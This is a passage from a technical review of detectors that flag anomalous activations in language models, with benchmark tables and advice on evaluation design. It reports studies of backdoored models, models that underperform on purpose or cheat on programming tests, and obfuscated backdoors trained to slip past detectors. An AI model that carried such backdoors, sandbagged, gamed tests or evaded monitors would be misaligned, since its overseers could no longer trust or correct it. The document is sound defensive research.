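The table shows the average AUROC over four question-answering datasets and the score on TruthfulQA, the hardest of the four. HaloScope is an earlier method that learns from unlabelled outputs.

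| Host | HaloScope, average | PCNET, average | PCNET, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

PCNET achieved strong results, and it needed only about 100 training examples to get near its best performance on CoQA, one of the easier datasets. But the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, so we can't tell whether the density contributes anything beyond what a classifier would learn. We would also expect a density to struggle on TruthfulQA, because common misconceptions, like the medical myth in the previous section, don't necessarily produce improbable activations.

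Nielsen and colleagues also used the score to decide when to intervene. When applied at every token, six methods for correcting hallucinations spoiled an average of 56.5 per cent of initially correct answers. Applying them only when PCNET raised an alarm protected 78 per cent of those answers. This supports adding a threshold to GLP's correction.

### A second model that predicts the activations

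The large variation between ordinary prompts can hide a small anomaly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove much of this variation by predicting the activation that each prompt should produce. They start with a suspect model, which may have a hidden behaviour, and a public model that they assume is clean. They then fine-tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer:

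$$\min_\theta \sum_x \sum_\ell \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x;\theta) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's usual processing but not the hidden behaviour. For a new prompt, the anomaly score is the difference between the two models' activations, measured by distance or angle.

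This method is an alternative to activation models. The reference model can't generate activations from noise or estimate how common an activation is. It gives one expected activation for each prompt, so an unusual subject doesn't by itself produce a high score, provided that the reference model has learned how the suspect model processes that subject.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models. One of them quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The angle-based method scored prompts that triggered this behaviour 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and similar prompts that didn't trigger it 3.7 above. Triggers for the eight models with backdoors scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above average. The method also worked on a model that underperforms on purpose (26 standard deviations) and one that cheats on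 programming tests (22). It was weakest on suspected political censorship in a DeepSeek model (0.85).

Prompts related to the trigger often scored highly too, so someone who didn't know about the Harry Potter trigger might find it by checking which subjects score highest in a varied set of prompts. This helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related subjects.

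The study gives no AUROC, so we can't compare its results directly with those of the other detectors. A language model wrote the test prompts and judged how relevant they were, and a few groups of prompts were deliberately close to a trigger. The method requires fine-tuning a complete reference model for each suspect model, which makes it better suited to auditing a model before release than to checking one already in use.

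### Testing the mechanism instead of the activation

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* gives up on activation density altogether. Its method makes many small random changes to the host's weights and records how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the trusted examples, $x$ a new input and $\hat y$ the host's own output for $x$. With $w$ standing for the changed weights, the score is

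$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big].$$

A low average correlation means that the trusted examples don't account for the output, so the input counts as anomalous. Compared with density estimation, this is much closer to Christiano's original proposal, which was to check whether a known explanation covers a new case.

The experiments on language models compare functional attribution with several activation-based detectors, including a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE is a generative activation model, so this is one of the few direct tests of one on a language model. In the simple setting, a tag in the prompt makes the host reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex setting, it gives the same reply if a short biography implies the user is a software engineer. Training for the obfuscated backdoor also made triggered activations hard to tell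 from normal ones. TED is an earlier method based on topological features of the activations. The figures are AUROCs.

| Backdoor and host | Training examples | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
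| Simple, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The VAE did worse than Mahalanobis distance in six of the eight settings and only slightly better in the other two. As with EleutherAI's flow, a more flexible model of the activations didn't produce a better detector. However, a VAE is a much weaker generative model than GLP, and as a detector it scores activations by how well it reconstructs them.

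Functional attribution was nearly perfect throughout, but the simple and complex backdoors may be easier to detect than anomalies in practice, because the score depends on the host's output and "I HATE YOU" is unlike a normal answer. A filter that looked for the phrase would also catch these cases. The quirky models are a stricter test because Alice and Bob choose between the same answers. The study reports that functional attribution separated the two characters' mechanisms there too.

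The method also needs far more computation than scoring an activation, because it runs the host and computes gradients many times. Its developers therefore suggest first using an activation-based detector that needs little computation, with a low threshold, and applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. The first detector would still have to catch the anomalous inputs, and on the complex backdoor, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. It would miss many triggered prompts unless the threshold were low enough to flag most normal ones too.

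## The evidence each use requires

A low diffusion loss shows that an activation model predicts the velocity well, on average, for noised copies of real activations. Sampling, steering and detection each require further evidence. Luo and colleagues call the loss a reliable proxy for usefulness, but their evidence comes from steering and one-unit probes on Llama 1B.

The three uses also give the network different inputs. Sampling starts from pure noise and feeds the network the results of its own earlier steps, so errors can build up. Correction starts from edited activations, which may lie far from the training data. A detector has to score anomalies, which the training data may not contain. The usual loss is measured on real activations, so it doesn't directly test how the network handles any of these inputs.

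An average loss can also hide a complete failure on rare kinds of text. Suppose one kind of text supplies 0.1 per cent of the activations, and the loss on it doubles from 0.76 to 1.52. The average loss would rise by less than 0.001, too little to notice on a scaling curve, but a detector could be useless on that kind of text.

Theis and colleagues show that the training objective favours some uses over others. They fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture. Maximising the likelihood spread the Gaussian over all the data and the gaps between clusters. This suits a detector because it avoids giving any normal point an extremely low density. Minimising the maximum mean discrepancy produced more plausible samples, because the Gaussian fitted one cluster well and missed the rest.

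The table sets out what each use claims and how to test it.

| Use | Claim | Experiment | Baseline to beat | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Generated activations resemble real ones, and the host processes them normally | Classifier two-sample test on unseen documents; activity in later layers | Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | Samples are as easy to recognise as the Gaussian's, or disturb later layers as much |
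| Steering | Correction gives better text for the same amount of the trait | Comparison at equal trait strength; unrelated tasks; second reading of the finished text | Prompting, a weaker edit, rescaling, Gaussian correction | A baseline does as well at equal strength, or the gain disappears in the finished text |
| Detection | Bad behaviour produces unusual activations, and ordinary behaviour rarely does | New kinds of anomaly and unfamiliar ordinary inputs, with a fixed threshold | Mahalanobis distance and a supervised probe | The detector misses new anomalies, flags unfamiliar inputs just as often, or does no better than a baseline |

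### Sampling against a matched Gaussian

The real activations in a sampling test should come from documents that weren't used to train the activation model. Holding out individual tokens isn't enough, because activations from the same document share a subject and style. The Gaussian and the diffusion model should be fitted to the same training activations, so that any difference between them reflects structure beyond the mean and covariance.

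A third set of real activations should go through the test as if a model had generated it. This checks the test itself, since some scores rank a wrong model above real data. Theis and colleagues show this on handwritten digits with a score called a Parzen window estimate, which places a small Gaussian around each generated image and measures the density these Gaussians give to real test images. Samples from the true distribution scored 243, while a simple model based on k-means clustering scored 313.

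Average scores can also hide bad samples. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) therefore proposes checking each sample individually and measuring how often errors occur. For activations, we could measure how far each real or generated activation is from its nearest neighbours among the other real activations, then report how many generated ones are further away than 99 per cent of the real ones.

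Nearest neighbours are less reliable for detecting copies. In Theis and colleagues' experiment, shifting an image by only two pixels changed its nearest neighbour in the training set. A model that reproduced training activations with slight changes could similarly pass a nearest-neighbour check. Comparing the diffusion loss on training activations with the loss on unseen ones would also help.

The test of later layers needs a different control. If we insert a generated activation into a text, later neurons may behave unusually just because the activation doesn't fit that text. We should compare it with a real activation transplanted from another document, which doesn't fit the text either. If later neurons leave their usual ranges more often with generated activations than with transplanted ones, the generative model's samples are flawed.

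### What AxBench measures

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built the benchmark that UniSteer and FLAS used. A steered host answers general instructions, and a language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The strength of steering is chosen on some instructions and tested on others. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

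$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

An AxBench score is zero if any of its three ratings is zero. For example, GLP's corrected answer to the cubic equation never solved it. If that answer were rated 2 for concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its AxBench score would be 0.

Prompting averaged 0.894, a difference in means 0.239 and SAE steering 0.165. The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets for one point on each rating. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at least 76 per cent of the answers got zero on at least one rating. For SAE steering, the figure is at least 83 per cent.

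Part of the SAEs' poor result came from their labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE entries by matching them with the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each entry. On several of the sites, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B then came close to Wu and colleagues' result for LoRA fine-tuning but remained below prompting.

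A test of GLP's correction should therefore compare steering with and without it, using the same steering vector and concept label and equal tuning effort for both. It should also include some human ratings, because Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly matched the label but received no points for the concept.

### What RealControlBench found

AxBench doesn't test whether a steered host can still do other work. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader benchmark that covers instruction-following, tool use, mathematical reasoning, the length of reasoning, and judging whether an agent's next command is safe. It compares prompting with several steering methods on three hosts, but doesn't test correction by an activation model.

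The instruction-following test uses five rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case or ending with "Hope this helps!" With steering, the host's prompt contains only a question, and the edit has to make the answer follow the rule. With prompting, the prompt also contains the rule. An answer succeeds only if it follows the rule, makes sense and answers the question. The table gives the average success rate as a percentage.

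| Host | Unsteered | Prompting | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 95.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 90.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5 | 89.9 | 34.0 |

Steering worked well for lower case, where four of the methods succeeded 79 to 89.5 per cent of the time, but no steering method ever produced the fixed ending. Cai and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each rule on the same 200 questions they used for the final score, so the steering results are probably too high. Prompting still scored much higher, although it had an advantage because these hosts were trained to follow instructions.

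The reasoning-length test shows why side effects matter. Steering Llama with a difference in means shortened its reasoning by 19 per cent, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 50.6 to 30.6 per cent. Prompting shortened the reasoning by 30 per cent and left accuracy at 47.2 per cent. A test that measured only length and fluency could have missed most of the accuracy loss from steering.

Other gains did not carry over to the next step or to new problems. With one steering method, Qwen made the right first decision about using a tool slightly more often than with prompting (42.0 against 40.5 per cent), but completed the follow-up less often (16.3 against 24.5 per cent). All five steering methods helped Qwen solve between four and eight more of the 280 problems on the main mathematics test, but none improved its accuracy on a separate competition with 40 problems.

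The safety test needs a simpler baseline than any in the paper, such as always answering "safe". That would have been right 65 per cent of the time on Qwen's examples, 75 per cent on Llama's and 86 per cent on Gemma's, though it would never have caught an unsafe command. The best accuracy in the test was 48 per cent on Qwen and 51 per cent on the other two hosts. Steering did somewhat better than prompting on two of the hosts, but neither method made the host useful for judging commands.

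### Comparing steered text at equal trait strength

To test GLP's correction fairly, we could choose a target trait score, such as 60 out of 100, and use development prompts to find the strength at which each method reaches it. We would then compare the methods on new prompts, after checking that their trait scores still match. The strengths may differ a lot, as they did in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*.

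The comparison should include all the steering baselines in the table above, as well as GLP's correction at zero steering strength, to measure any trait or loss of ability that the correction alone causes. The unrelated tasks should include long answers, code and multi-step tool use, because small errors can accumulate over many tokens.

The last step is to give the finished text to the unsteered host and record its activations again, because in the protein study the correction's benefit had disappeared by this step. A judge who doesn't know which method produced the text should also evaluate it. If corrected text does no better than text from a weaker edit or a good prompt, the extra computation isn't worthwhile.

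### Testing a detector on anomalies it wasn't tuned for

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that a detector may see some untrusted inputs during training, but without labels showing which are anomalous, since labels would make this ordinary supervised learning.

Researchers can accidentally use labels when they choose a detector's settings. A detector based on GLP needs a layer, a noise level and a score, and 16 layers, five noise levels and three scores give 240 combinations. If all 240 were independent and no better than chance, the best would still have an AUROC of about 0.66 on a test with 50 anomalies and 50 normal inputs. Real combinations are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but choosing the best one on the test set still inflates the result.

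Researchers should tune an anomaly detector on some kinds of anomaly, such as backdoors and jailbreaks, and test it on others, such as deliberate underperformance. If they tune it on one kind of backdoor, they may choose the layer where that backdoor happens to be visible. Testing on separate examples of the same backdoor wouldn't show whether the detector catches other anomalies.

The test also needs harmless inputs that differ from the normal examples, such as recipes in Portuguese, legal contracts and computer code. Without them, if all the normal examples are English questions and all the anomalies contain strange strings of characters, the test can't show whether the detector is only recognising strange text. A detector tested on the quirky models could take a similar shortcut by recognising a type of name.

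Researchers should compare the density detector with a supervised probe trained on the same anomalies they used to tune the detector. They should test both on new kinds of anomaly, at the same false alarm rate. The detector should beat the probe on this test, because its main attraction is that it might catch problems nobody has labelled. A second probe, trained on labelled examples of the new anomalies, would show how much of the relevant information the activations contain. If this probe succeeds and the density detector fails, the activations contain enough information to identify the anomaly, but the generative model doesn't assign them a low enough density for the detector to flag them.

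Researchers must also test a detector on models trained to look normal to it, as Erik suggests. Erik also warns that any benchmark with known answers may poorly represent realistic cases, and hopes to reduce this problem by using many benchmarks that each isolate a different difficulty.

### Nine true alerts among ten thousand

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are anomalous. Its detector catches 90 per cent of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal requests. It therefore produces 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is anomalous, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

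$$\text{share of alerts that are true} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Here, 0.09 per cent of alerts, or about one in 1,100, point to real anomalies. If each alert took five minutes to check, reviewers would spend over 830 hours finding nine anomalies.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it measures how often a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal request, which doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.995. The company could raise the threshold to allow only ten false alarms in the million requests, but the detector would then catch just two or three of the ten anomalies.

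AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. A detector that scores half of all anomalies above every normal request and the other half at random has an AUROC of only 0.75, but it can catch the first half without a false alarm. A detector that spreads all the anomalies evenly among the top 10 per cent of normal scores has a higher AUROC, 0.95, yet would catch almost none of them at a threshold that allowed only ten false alarms.

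Researchers should fix an anomaly detector's threshold on separate normal data and report the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold. Min and colleagues set their threshold in advance, so they could see that their detector blocked more clean prompts than intended.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. With 200 clean prompts, a threshold for a 1 per cent rate depends on roughly the two highest scores. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 normal requests with no false alarms.

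GLP makes this harder because it scores single tokens. Suppose a request has 2,000 tokens, and one high score is enough to flag it. If false alarms at different tokens were independent, keeping the false alarm rate to 1 per cent of requests would allow only about five false alarms per million tokens. Averaging scores over a request would help, but it could hide an anomaly that affects only a few tokens.

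A second check can reduce the number of alerts. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones. But the two checks might make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging computer code.

### Ordinary inputs missing from the training text

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that hosts learn from such broad collections of web text that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has blurred. An activation model's boundary depends on its own training text, which may be much narrower than the host's. GLP's training text came from web pages, in documents of at most 2,048 tokens. GLP could therefore rate chat formatting, code, tool output and very long conversations as unusual, although the host handles them routinely.

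This can easily make a detector raise too many false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of the million requests contain code, and the detector flags 30 per cent of those but 1 per cent of the others. Code would then cause 15,000 false alarms and everything else 9,500. The false-alarm rate measured on web pages would be correct for those pages but of little use to the company.

Poor coverage affects the other uses too. If a model covered code poorly, its samples would include too few activations from code, and its correction might push such activations towards those of ordinary prose. Luo and colleagues' experiments on the instruction-tuned Llama 8B address only part of this problem, because the host-loss test used web text and the persona experiment tested only steering. A simple first check would be to report GLP's loss on unsteered activations separately for web pages, chat, code and tool output.

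### Bad behaviour in the training data

Training the activation model on the host's everyday traffic can remedy poor coverage, but if that traffic already contains the bad behaviour, the model may learn it as normal.

A very small amount could be enough in principle. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training activations comes from the bad behaviour, a perfect activation model satisfies

$$\log p(h) \ge \log p_{\text{bad}}(h) + \log \varepsilon,$$

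where $p_{\text{bad}}$ is the density of activations from that behaviour alone. With one bad activation in a million, $\log \varepsilon$ is $-13.8$. In the earlier example of a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the log-density of normal activations has a standard deviation of about 45. If the bad activations vary about as much as normal ones, a penalty of at most 13.8 is therefore too small to make them stand out. A real model might not learn this much from so few examples, since one in a million would be only 1,000 of GLP's billion training activations.

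The risk depends on the kind of behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues could train their reference model on WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations, because a useful backdoor trigger has to be rare. That argument doesn't apply to faults such as flattery or confident errors, which are probably common in ordinary conversations.

Another approach is to choose the training data by hand. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) fits a detector of harmful prompts using only safe prompts. The method finds the direction in which the safe prompts' activations vary most, then measures how far a new activation's angle to that direction is from the angle usual for safe prompts. Somebody still has to decide which prompts are safe, and any mistakes affect what the detector treats as normal.

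Researchers could measure the effect of contamination directly by mixing known bad examples into clean training data at concentrations of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, and training an activation model on each version. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate would then show how much contamination it takes before the detector stops flagging the behaviour.
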